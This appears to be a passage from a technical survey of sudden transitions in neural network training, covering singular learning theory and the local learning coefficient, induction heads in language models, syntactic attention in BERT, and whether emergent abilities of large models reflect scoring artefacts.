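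*Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024) is an interview with a mathematician who has applied the theory to neural networks. Murfet's simplest example is a model with ten parameters whose loss is a sum of squared parameters. If all ten squares appear in the sum, there is a single best point. If only eight appear, the other two parameters can change without affecting the loss, so the best settings form a plane. The local learning coefficient, λ, is here half the number of squares, so 5 in the first case and 4 in the second.

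*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives a general definition of the coefficient in terms of volume. Near a solution, the settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by no more than ε occupy a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ when ε is small, and the coefficient is the exponent λ. For one parameter w with loss w², these settings form an interval of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. A low λ therefore means that many nearby settings do almost as well as the solution. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed the coefficient as a measure of a network's complexity.

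For the pentagon and hexagon, counting free parameters is enough to find λ. The hexagon's only freedom is rotation, so 17 of its 18 parameters are constrained and its λ is 8.5. The pentagon can also rotate, and small changes to the missing feature's arrow and bias have no effect as long as the bias is negative. It therefore has four free parameters and 14 constrained ones, and its λ is 7. The table includes two variants in which the network always outputs 1/12, the average value, for one missing feature.

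| Arrangement | Features with arrows | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, with a constant guess for one missing feature | 4 | 0.104 | about 5 (estimated) |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.069 | 7 |
| Pentagon, with a constant guess for the missing feature | 5 | 0.062 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0.048 | 8.5 |

Nobody can count free parameters this way in a large network, so researchers estimate λ. They use noisy gradient steps to move the parameters around near their trained values, and measure how much the loss rises on average. Murfet told Filan that these estimates were accurate in linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theorists know the true values. There was no such check for language models, and Murfet trusted changes in the estimate more than its absolute value.

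### Free energy and the switch between solutions

Singular learning theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner. Such a learner does not settle on one setting of the parameters but spreads its belief over all of them. After n examples, the belief in a setting with average loss L is proportional to e^(−nL), multiplied by the belief it had before any data arrived, called the prior. Near a solution, the settings that keep a substantial share of belief are those whose loss is within about 1/n of the solution's. Their volume is roughly proportional to (1/n)^λ, so the region's total belief is roughly proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The free energy F is the negative logarithm of this total:

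F = nL + λ ln n

The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. The loss term grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the complexity term grows only with the logarithm of n. A simple solution with a higher loss may therefore have the lower free energy when there are few examples, but with enough examples the solution with the lower loss always does.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 2, while solution B has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 5. Their free energies are equal when 0.01n = 3 ln n, which happens at about n = 2,300 examples.

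| Examples | F for A | F for B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 124.5 | 45,000 to 1 for A |
| 2,000 | 215.2 | 218.0 | 16 to 1 for A |
| 2,325 | 248.0 | 248.0 | Even |
| 2,700 | 285.8 | 282.5 | 27 to 1 for B |
| 4,000 | 416.6 | 401.5 | 3.7 million to 1 for B |

Both free energies change smoothly with n, but the odds depend exponentially on their difference, so posterior probability shifts from A to B over a fairly narrow range of n, in what is called a Bayesian phase transition.

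Chen and colleagues tested the formula on the switch from pentagon to hexagon. With only the two terms above, it predicts the switch at about 445 examples. The full formula also has smaller, poorly understood terms. Chen and colleagues assumed that the most important of these came from the prior, which favoured small parameters and so penalised the hexagon's longer arrows. Including the prior's effect moved the prediction to 601. They then sampled from the learner's actual distribution of belief, using ten data sets for each value of n, and saw the hexagon overtake the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

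This is a success for a formula that is exact only as n goes to infinity. But the added term, which matters less as n grows, supplies about a quarter of the predicted number and could matter more at small n. Below about 400 examples, Chen and colleagues could no longer classify the samples reliably.

### From Bayesian transitions to training

The Bayesian transition happens as the amount of data grows, without any network being trained. In a training run, the data stay fixed while the parameters change. The parameters also have to move through neighbouring settings one at a time, whereas posterior probability can shift between distant regions without passing through the settings between them.

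The two kinds of transition have a common cause, because the learner's belief concentrates around the same critical points that slow gradient descent. Chen and colleagues conjecture that every transition in training has a "Bayesian antecedent", a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions, though they say that the two kinds of transition need not be related.

The converse of the conjecture already looks doubtful, because Chen and colleagues never saw a training run go from the pentagon to the hexagon. The formula for the outputs suggests why. If the missing feature's arrow has zero length and its bias is negative, its output is zero for every input and stays zero after any small change. The gradient for those three parameters is exactly zero, so training gets no signal to grow a sixth arrow. These same three free parameters make the pentagon's λ lower than the hexagon's. The flatness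 that makes a Bayesian learner favor the pentagon when data are scarce can therefore also keep gradient descent there, however much data it has.

The evidence for the conjecture is mixed. Chen and colleagues observed eight different transitions in training. Free-energy curves suggested an antecedent for six and were inconclusive for the other two. However, seven of the eight start from some form of square. The squares lie exactly where the loss formula changes form, so the loss there lacks the smoothness the theory assumes, and Chen and colleagues had to estimate λ for them. For the most degenerate squares the estimate was negative, which the true value cannot be, although the ordering of the estimates still seemed right.

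The test is also easier to pass than it looks. If one solution has a lower loss and a higher λ than another, their free energies must cross at some n, ignoring smaller terms. A transition that lowers the loss and raises complexity will therefore almost always have an antecedent. The informative part of the conjecture is that training moves only towards solutions that are both more accurate and more complex.

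Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, found the same pattern in an agent that learns from rewards. They proved a version of the free-energy formula for this setting and trained a network to steer a mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In one run, the mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top-left corner, where the cheese often was, and finally went straight to the cheese. The estimated λ rose sharply at each change. During the last stage it slowly fell in every run, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, so λ can vary without a visible change in ability. Elliott and colleagues call the precise relation between the Bayesian distribution and gradient descent "an open challenge".

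In grokking, λ appears to change in the opposite direction. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks learning modular addition and describes the late jump as a move from a memorising solution with a higher λ to a generalising one with a lower λ. Both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, so their nL terms are nearly equal and the theory favours the one with the lower λ. This preference does not change during training, because the data do not change. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the theory ranks the solutions, while training dynamics determine when the network moves between them. Such a jump has no obvious Bayesian antecedent, since the free energies need not cross as n grows. Because λ falls in this case, a rising λ cannot serve as a general sign of a sudden gain.

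### The case for developmental interpretability

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and colleagues, 2023) proposes a research programme based on these ideas. Interpretability researchers usually study a network after training, but Hoogland and colleagues would rather follow its structure as it forms, one transition at a time, much as a biologist studies a developing embryo. Their working hypothesis is that enough of what a network knows arrives in transitions to make them a useful organising principle, though they don't expect all of it to.

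Hoogland and colleagues give several reasons for starting with transitions. Measures such as λ, unlike Nanda and colleagues' progress measures, can make transitions easy to detect without any prior idea of what the network is learning. Structures that form at transitions may also recur across networks, as organs recur across animals of one species, and a science of interpretability needs some such regularity. The modest aim is to identify when a structural change happened and which weights it involved, so that researchers know when and where to look for a circuit. The more ambitious hope is to explain circuits themselves by changes in the geometry of the loss. They acknowledge a debt to René Thom, the founder of catastrophe theory.

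They acknowledge that a training run resembles a single particle, which in physics does not undergo a phase transition. They nevertheless conjecture that most of the jumps people call phase transitions in training are phase transitions in the theory's sense. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the resulting method, which is to model training as idealised Bayesian learning, use the theory to predict stages, and look for those stages in real networks. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) still uses this method, treating the neighbourhood of each point in training as a separate small Bayesian model. Simon and colleagues think the programme has the same goal as learning mechanics but uses different tools.

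Hoogland and colleagues also list ways the programme could fail. Transitions might account for too little of a network's structure, or happen so often that nobody can sort through them. A single transition might involve most of the network, which would leave researchers with as much to interpret as before. Or the structures might form separately, and researchers might have no way to combine them into an understanding of the whole.

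Some of these worries are pressing for large models because their loss usually falls smoothly. Murfet suggested to Filan that a large model learns many things at once, so steady progress in other skills hides a plateau in one. Researchers can look for such hidden transitions by freezing all the weights outside one component and estimating λ for that component. Murfet and colleagues have reported stages of this kind in small language models, but in 2024 Murfet said it was still unclear whether the theory's transitions matter in very large ones.

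### Objections to the theory

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. A common explanation is that a low λ means a simple function, and that simple functions generalise well. Skalse replies that λ depends on how a model's parameters encode its functions, and describes a 15-parameter model for fitting polynomials as an example. The model has so many redundant parameters devoted to the fourth power of x that the theory would favour a needlessly complicated curve. It satisfies the theory's assumptions but would generalise badly from little data.

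Murfet agreed that such models are possible. He said the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all, but does not explain why neural networks in particular do so on real data. He accepted that some popular accounts had given readers the wrong impression about this. Both researchers expected the theory to be more useful for understanding transitions. Skalse's point still matters to transitions, because a rise in λ shows that the network's new solution tolerates fewer changes to its parameters, but does not show that the network has learned a more sophisticated function.

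The free-energy formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data, and the essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that its errors on finite data could be enormous in networks with many parameters. Chen and colleagues' experiment answers this objection for a network with 18 parameters, but it gives little reassurance about one with billions.

Critics of the programme also object that researchers call almost any S-shaped loss curve a phase transition. Saxe and colleagues' two-weight example produces such a curve, so one can't infer anything about free energy from the curve alone. Defenders can answer that a jump in training is defined separately, as a move from near one critical point to near another, and that researchers can then use estimates of λ to test for a Bayesian counterpart. Chen and colleagues could check both claims in the toy model because they knew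 its critical points. Nobody knows the critical points of most networks, so for those the objection stands until someone finds other evidence. Researchers disagree even about whether grokking is a phase transition. Bi and colleagues cite several groups that treat it as one and another that instead compares it to the slow relaxation of glass.

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested the hypothesis, borrowed from the chemistry of reaction rates, that the time a network takes to make a transition depends exponentially on the difference in free energy between its old and new states. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. The trend among those 168 ran in the predicted direction, but with wide scatter. Another 60 runs on the toy model of superposition were inconclusive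 because the direction of the trend depended on the method used to pick out transitions from the loss curve.

This is weak evidence against the theory, because the theory does not include the hypothesis. In chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference between the states. Lakkapragada measured only the difference and left estimating the barrier to future work. Nobody has yet used free energy to predict when a particular training run will jump.

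### Where the shape is the mechanism

The toy model account explains what the network gains much better than other accounts based on the geometry of the loss, because the polygon is a critical point and also shows how the network works. Each arrow stores one feature, the angles between arrows determine how much the features interfere, and the biases suppress the interference. When Chen and colleagues identified the critical point, they had therefore also identified the circuit.

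Researchers can also estimate the loss and λ in larger networks, but these quantities are less informative. The hexagon and the pentagon with a constant guess have the same λ of 8.5, yet the hexagon stores six features and the pentagon five. Their losses differ, but no one could work out from the loss and λ alone that either network arranges arrows in a polygon, or how many arrows the polygon has. Chen and colleagues could interpret the staircases because they also had drawings of the parameters. In a large network, researchers may still be able to use a jump in λ to decide where to start looking, as Hoogland and colleagues hope, but they would have to find the mechanism by other means.

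## Induction heads: a known circuit and a sudden gain in language models

Early in training, language models gain one ability so abruptly that the change is visible in their overall loss. Researchers had already worked out a circuit in small models that could produce this ability, so they could test whether the circuit's formation caused the gain. Other researchers then tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) as similar models trained. Pattern-level and mechanistic explanations can therefore be compared on networks trained on real text.

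### A circuit that copies

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. In in-context learning, the model uses earlier text to predict later text without any change to its parameters. People rely on this when they put a few worked examples into a prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures in-context learning more broadly, with a score equal to the loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the loss at the 50th.

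The induction circuit improves this score by continuing patterns that have already occurred. Given the tokens A B C A B, it predicts C. The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position, and copies information from the positions whose keys match the query.

The first of the two is a previous-token head, which adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of the first C therefore also records that B came before it. At the second B, the induction head's query matches keys that record B as the preceding token, so the head attends to the first C and raises the score of C as the next token.

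The rule works whatever A, B and C are, so Olsson and colleagues could identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice. A head qualifies if, during the repetition, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it. An ordinary transformer with one layer cannot contain the circuit, because the induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer.

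The same group had traced this circuit in the parameters of small models that have attention heads but no other processing layers. They also saw signs of a different circuit in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In that circuit, the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the token after that copy. Two networks can therefore show the same copying behaviour while using different mechanisms.

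### The change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In-context learning improved abruptly in the models with more than one layer, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, or 1 and 3 billion in the small models. Before the improvement, the loss at the 500th token of the context was less than 0.15 lower than at the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 lower, so the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. The difference stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training and was similar in models of very different sizes.

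Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning. The overall loss curve also had a small bump in that window, where it briefly fell more steeply before flattening again. Learning arithmetic, by contrast, would barely change the average loss over so many tokens.

Olsson and colleagues compared predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the change. The models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before. A circuit that copies earlier continuations should make this mistake, whereas a general improvement in reading would not obviously cause it.

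Even so, induction heads and the sudden gain may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might learn at this point to combine heads across layers, which would allow many circuits to form at once. Induction heads would then be only the easiest of these circuits to recognise. The timing is also less certain in the larger models, because the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each training run.

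### Making the circuit form earlier

To test for a common cause, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads were easier to form. They replaced the key k at each position j with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

k_j → s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. When s is small, the key at C mostly describes B, so an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues call this a "smeared key".

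If induction heads are the main source of the gain, one-layer models with smeared keys should acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models should acquire it sooner. If the heads are one of several sources, part of the improvement in two-layer models should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results matched the first prediction. Because a one-layer model has no layers to combine, they are also evidence against the idea that the gain requires a general ability to combine layers.

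Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from trained models, a procedure called ablation. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads, from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training. They regard ablation as their strongest evidence, and it is the best evidence about which parts a trained model uses. But Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that stage. The ability could have arisen in other parts of the network and come to depend on induction heads later.

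Smeared keys instead affect when the circuit can form and in which models. When the circuit could form earlier, the ability appeared earlier, and a model that normally lacks the ability gained it once the circuit could form there. This is better evidence than ablation about what caused the gain, which is an event, while ablation is better evidence about the trained model's capacity. The two experiments therefore correspond to Povich's distinction between explaining events and explaining capacities.

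Smeared keys should help with any computation that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens, so they may have made other computations easier besides induction. Olsson and colleagues tested them only in models with one or two layers, and ran no ablations on their full-scale models. In the full-scale models, they found induction heads that also performed more abstract tasks. One attended to matching words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another, given made-up examples of a classification rule, placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. These cases make it plausible that induction heads account for much of the in-context learning in large models, but they do not measure how much.

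The ability may also come to depend on a different circuit from the one that produced the gain. Barez and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt in which some induction heads later turn into function vector heads, which represent the task that a set of examples illustrates. These heads become the main contributors to learning from examples in a prompt. The mechanism can therefore change after the jump even if the in-context learning score stays flat.

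### Stages in the local learning coefficient

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, studied the same change through geometry. They trained a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters and estimated its LLC at many points in training. They marked a stage boundary wherever the smoothed LLC curve briefly levelled off, which gave five stages. The changes in loss and LLC in the table come from the first version of the paper, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*.

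| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | It learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | It begins to use word order and learns common short phrases |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads develop |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
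| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Training converges |

An automatic procedure placed these boundaries using only the LLC curve, and other training runs gave similar divisions. In this sense, researchers could identify the stages from the geometry without knowing anything about circuits, as the founders of developmental interpretability had hoped.

But interpreting the stages depended on earlier discoveries. Hoogland and colleagues chose this architecture because researchers had already found induction heads in it. They used scores designed to detect previous-token heads and induction heads to identify what happened in LM3 and LM4. The LLC curve alone would have shown that the model changed between steps 8,500 and 17,000, but not that it had learned to copy.

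The circuit also formed over three stages, so the stage boundaries do not isolate its formation. During LM2, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns, the heads that would later form the circuit began to read from and write to the same part of the network's internal activity. The previous-token heads strengthened through LM3 and LM4, and the induction heads followed in LM4.

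LM3 is the hardest stage for the theory to explain. Both the loss and the estimated LLC fell, so the two main terms of the free-energy formula favour the later solution at every amount of data and give no critical number of examples at which a Bayesian learner would switch to it. Hoogland and colleagues call explaining such stages an open problem. They suspect an interaction between heads but have not identified one.

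Their results were similarly mixed for a second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters. Each of its inputs was a series of number pairs generated by a hidden linear rule, which it had to infer from the earlier pairs. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to ignore the examples and guess the average answer, zero. It acquired in-context learning between steps 1,000 and 40,000. Over the next 280,000 steps, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and its LLC fell substantially. Many of the weights that rescale its internal activity shrank to zero in this period. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this made the output insensitive to many other parameters, which would lower the LLC. They found no significant change in the fifth and last stage, so a stage in the LLC need not correspond to a change researchers can identify.

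They also leave it to future work to establish whether changes in degeneracy cause the changes in structure and behaviour, which roughly coincide with the stages. The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, but they estimated it throughout training, when the network was probably not at a minimum.

Measurements on a 14-million-parameter model also bear on which signal comes first. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* tracks how strongly repeated pieces of text influence one another, a quantity derived from the same Bayesian framework. In snapshots taken every 100 steps, the induction score of the relevant heads, a measure designed for the known circuit, began to rise just before this influence did.

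### Geometry applied to single heads

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, use geometry to come closer to finding a mechanism. They estimated a weight-refined LLC for a single head, holding every other parameter fixed, and a data-refined LLC using the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code.

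The heads' weight-refined curves looked alike at first and then diverged. A standard clustering program sorted the curves into groups that matched the types of head Wang and colleagues had separately identified from the heads' behaviour. Induction heads had low coefficients, and the highest belonged to heads that memorise many multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have other tokens in between. This makes sense if the coefficient measures how much information a head's weights must hold, since a single copying rule takes less information to store than a long list of phrases.

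The model's two induction heads had almost the same weight-refined LLC at the end of training, but on code, one had a clearly higher value. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then removed each head in turn and found that the predictions that suffered most without this head involved more punctuation and special characters. The geometry had suggested a difference in function that the usual classification of the heads did not capture.

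It also led Wang and colleagues to a previously undescribed circuit. Early in training, a two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model, so they generated text with a one-layer model and measured each head's LLC on that text. This estimates how much information a head holds about the simple multigrams that a one-layer model can predict. From around LM3, these values fell relative to those on ordinary text. The fall was especially large in the first-layer multigram heads, which was surprising because ablation had shown that these heads worked mainly on multigrams throughout training.

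Wang and colleagues proposed that the first-layer heads were shifting from handling simple multigrams to supplying information to second-layer heads, which could then handle more complex ones. They checked this with methods that do not use the LLC. One second-layer head specialised in matching brackets. Late in training, it predicted nested brackets worse when they replaced the signals it received from the first-layer multigram heads with their averages. By the end of training, this replacement hardly affected its predictions for single pairs of brackets. The first-layer and second-layer heads had also become more closely connected during LM4, as the hypothesis required. One first-layer head had handled a different set of multigrams at step 8,500, before it became important for brackets.

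In this case the geometric clue came before the description of the circuit, but Wang and colleagues needed ablations to notice that it was surprising and further interventions to find out what the heads were doing. The measurements that matched known head types are weaker evidence of discovery, although they show that the refined LLC tracks something real. According to Barez and colleagues, the method requires a lot of computation and researchers have so far demonstrated it only on toy models.

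### A sharp change from gradual parts

An abrupt gain is not enough evidence that some part of the network switched on. Singh and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied small transformers that had to pick the correct label for an item from labelled examples in the context. The loss fell suddenly to almost zero as induction circuits formed, and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent. Cutting the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so nearly all of the direct contribution to the output came from the second-layer induction heads. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads had contributed directly.

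Barez and colleagues report that many heads in these experiments developed induction-like behaviour gradually. The heads' contributions were largely additive, and their combined effect produced the sharp change in the whole network.

A sum of gradual changes can look abrupt. Suppose a model must choose among 1,000 tokens that start with equal scores. Ten heads then each raise the correct token's score by an amount that grows steadily from 0 to 1. The model turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so the probability of the correct token is e^x/(e^x + 999), where x is the heads' total contribution.

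| Share of the heads' growth completed | Total contribution x | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5 | 13% |
| 75% | 7.5 | 64% |
| 100% | 10 | 96% |

The probability hardly changes during the first quarter and rises by about 50 percentage points during the third quarter. No individual head jumps in this way, because every head grows at a constant rate throughout. On its own, one fully grown head would raise the probability to only about 0.3 per cent.

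A correct account of the parts may therefore include no abrupt change. However, Olsson and colleagues saw the scores of individual induction heads rise abruptly in their language models, so researchers have to check in each network whether the parts themselves change abruptly or only their combined effect does.

### Why the circuit forms when it does

Neither the circuit nor the smeared-key experiment explains why an ordinary model forms induction heads after a few billion tokens rather than earlier or later. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) note in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that researchers understand fairly well how these heads behave, but not when and why they form in models trained on natural text.

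*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports evidence against the idea that the sudden change occurs because the model has just been trained on some especially useful text. The training examples that most influenced induction heads were spread evenly over the whole run, and their influence did not peak at the jump. The experimenters then replaced influential examples between steps 1,400 and 1,500, when the heads were emerging, with influential examples from earlier or later in training. Substitutes from every period worked better than random examples. The heads kept developing even when the experimenters hid 95 per cent of the training examples in that window.

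The paper concludes that the model steadily accumulates what it needs, and that the transition "occurs spontaneously" once the number of training tokens reaches a critical threshold. The experiments support the claim of steady accumulation, but the claim about the threshold restates what needs explaining, because the paper does not derive the threshold from anything measurable beforehand.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derive how long an induction head takes to emerge in a modified transformer trained on a minimal copying task. They found a simple structure in the weights that implement the head. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameter space, and found in experiments that only three of these dimensions account for the head's emergence. Within those three, the time until the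 head emerges grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context length should therefore roughly quadruple this time, once contexts are long enough for the formula to hold.

This explanation combines the two approaches. The circuit identifies the few directions in which the timing of the gain can be calculated, and the equations of training give that timing. Muşat and colleagues make a prediction that experimenters can test by changing the context length, but their simplified setting leaves out most of what a language model learns from text.

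A model may also use simpler strategies before the circuit forms. Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one and the model has to infer the probabilities from the context. Hoogland and colleagues report that these networks moved from simple statistics to more complex strategies, much as their own language model learned pairs of tokens and short phrases before induction.

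Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied the plateau before such jumps, mainly in shallow transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. During the plateau, the networks often developed an interpretable partial solution, while their outputs became repetitive and their internal representations of different tokens pointed in nearly the same direction. A network on a plateau can therefore have learned part of the task while still treating many different inputs almost alike. These findings describe the network's state before the jump but do not by themselves predict how long the plateau will last.

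### A second test: grammar in masked language models

Masked language models such as BERT learn by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of their attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Researchers call this syntactic attention structure and measure it by the share of grammatical links that can be recovered from the words the model attends to most strongly.

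Angelica Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) studied how the structure develops in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. According to Barez and colleagues, the structure emerged during a sharp fall in the loss, and accuracy on a grammar test improved only afterwards. Suppressing the structure during training delayed the grammatical ability. Hoogland and colleagues report that two measures of the network's complexity also spiked as the structure emerged.

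Chen's team hindered an attention structure and the ability came later, which complements the smeared-key experiment, where Olsson and colleagues made a circuit easier to form and the ability came sooner. Both teams intervened during training, so their results bear on what caused the gain. The order of events in BERT also makes it unlikely that the grammatical ability produced the attention structure. However, suppressing attention patterns could slow learning in other ways, so a delay alone does not show that the structure is the only route to grammar. The attention structure is also a looser description of a mechanism than the induction circuit, because it identifies which words the heads connect but not how the rest of the network uses those connections to judge a sentence.

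Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, asked whether the same structure appears suddenly as the amount of training data grows. They trained small BERT models from scratch on data sets of different sizes. They took each model from the point in training where it did best on held-out text, because a fixed stopping point can create a false threshold. The syntactic heads still emerged sharply over a characteristic range of data-set sizes, and runs differed most from one another near that range.

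They explain this with a much simpler model that they can solve. It receives a sequence of random noise tokens, one of which also contains a signal, and it must find that token. In one version, part of the signal is the same in every sequence and part flips its sign at random. Two identical heads can use the constant part, but to use the part that flips, they have to specialise, one for each sign.

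With few examples, the best solution keeps the heads identical. Above a critical number of examples per token dimension, the best solution has specialised heads, and the error curve has a kink at that point. In the limit of infinitely many dimensions and examples, this is a phase transition in the strict sense. If there are several signals of different strengths, the best solution picks them up one at a time, from strongest to weakest, as the number of examples grows. Linear networks learn their modes in a similar order during training, but here the order is a property of the best solutions and does not depend on how a network is trained.

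When the penalty on large weights is weak, the two heads can also become different by fitting chance patterns in the sample, without either one learning the flipping signal. A researcher who saw only that the heads had started to attend differently might wrongly conclude that the model had gained an ability.

Catteau and colleagues also connect the amount of data needed to the time needed. They consider a version in which a network with very small starting weights begins near a saddle and sees new examples at every step. Let D be the number of dimensions, η the size of the starting weights, and C the steepness with which the loss curves downwards from the saddle along the strongest signal. The time until the heads specialise is then approximately

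ln(√D/η)/C

while the critical number of examples per dimension, under a strong weight penalty λ, is approximately λ/C. A stronger signal raises C and so reduces both. Smaller starting weights lengthen only the wait, much as they do in a two-layer linear network. An experimenter could use this difference to separate the two causes, since a limit set by the data should stay in place when the training procedure changes, while a delay caused by the dynamics should move.

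This is one of the few results that connect a strict transition in the amount of data to a jump during training, a connection that Bi and colleagues' study of grokking did not make. It holds only for the simplified model and in extreme limits, and the derivation assumes a technical condition that Catteau and colleagues support with simulations but do not prove. They note that their experiments on BERT cannot establish a strict phase transition, and propose repeating them with models of several sizes. They add that other abilities may appear suddenly because of training dynamics alone, with no corresponding threshold in the data.

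## Abilities that appear with model size: a jump without a known mechanism

Researchers who studied the sudden gain in copying already had a circuit to look for, but nobody has found one for most of the abilities that language models acquire as they get larger, such as passing exams or solving word problems. Researchers also cannot watch these gains happen within a single network. They have instead looked for explanations in how tests are scored, the training data and chance.

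### The curves that started the debate

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They conclude that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. Their definition does not specify a mechanism. It also does not require a steep rise, although the curves they collected show one.

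In one test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. For three-digit addition alone, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives GPT-3 scores of 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. The last two models differ thirteenfold in size with no model between them, so these figures cannot show how steep the rise was.

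Those thresholds are now out of date, and Wei and colleagues never regarded them as fixed, since better training data can lower them. They also describe a case where a flat performance curve misled people. Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's later PaLM, a model of the same general type, scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters.

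Wei and colleagues offer only tentative explanations. A problem with many sequential steps may need a network with enough layers to carry them out, and a knowledge test may need enough parameters to store the facts. They also noticed a possible problem with scoring. On six tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores stayed near chance.

### How scoring can create a jump

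Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, expressed this observation as a formula. If a model gets each of an answer's L tokens right with probability p, independently of the others, its average exact-match score is p^L, because exact match gives credit only when every token is right. For ten tokens, as p rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.95, the average score rises from 0.11 to 0.35 to 0.60.

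The table extends this example to weaker models. The loss per token is −ln p, and it roughly halves from each row to the next. If loss falls as a power of model size, as it approximately does in practice, each model is larger than the one in the row above by about the same factor.

| Probability of each token being right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
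| 0.41 | 0.89 | 5.9 | 0.0001 |
| 0.64 | 0.45 | 3.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start, while the exact-match score stays near zero in the first two rows and then climbs. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 0.01, so the first model would almost certainly score zero. All-or-nothing scoring also produced the late jump in Levi and colleagues' linear student.

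Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models that added four-digit numbers and multiplied two-digit ones. They kept the models' answers but changed the score to count how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, and the sudden gain became smooth. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

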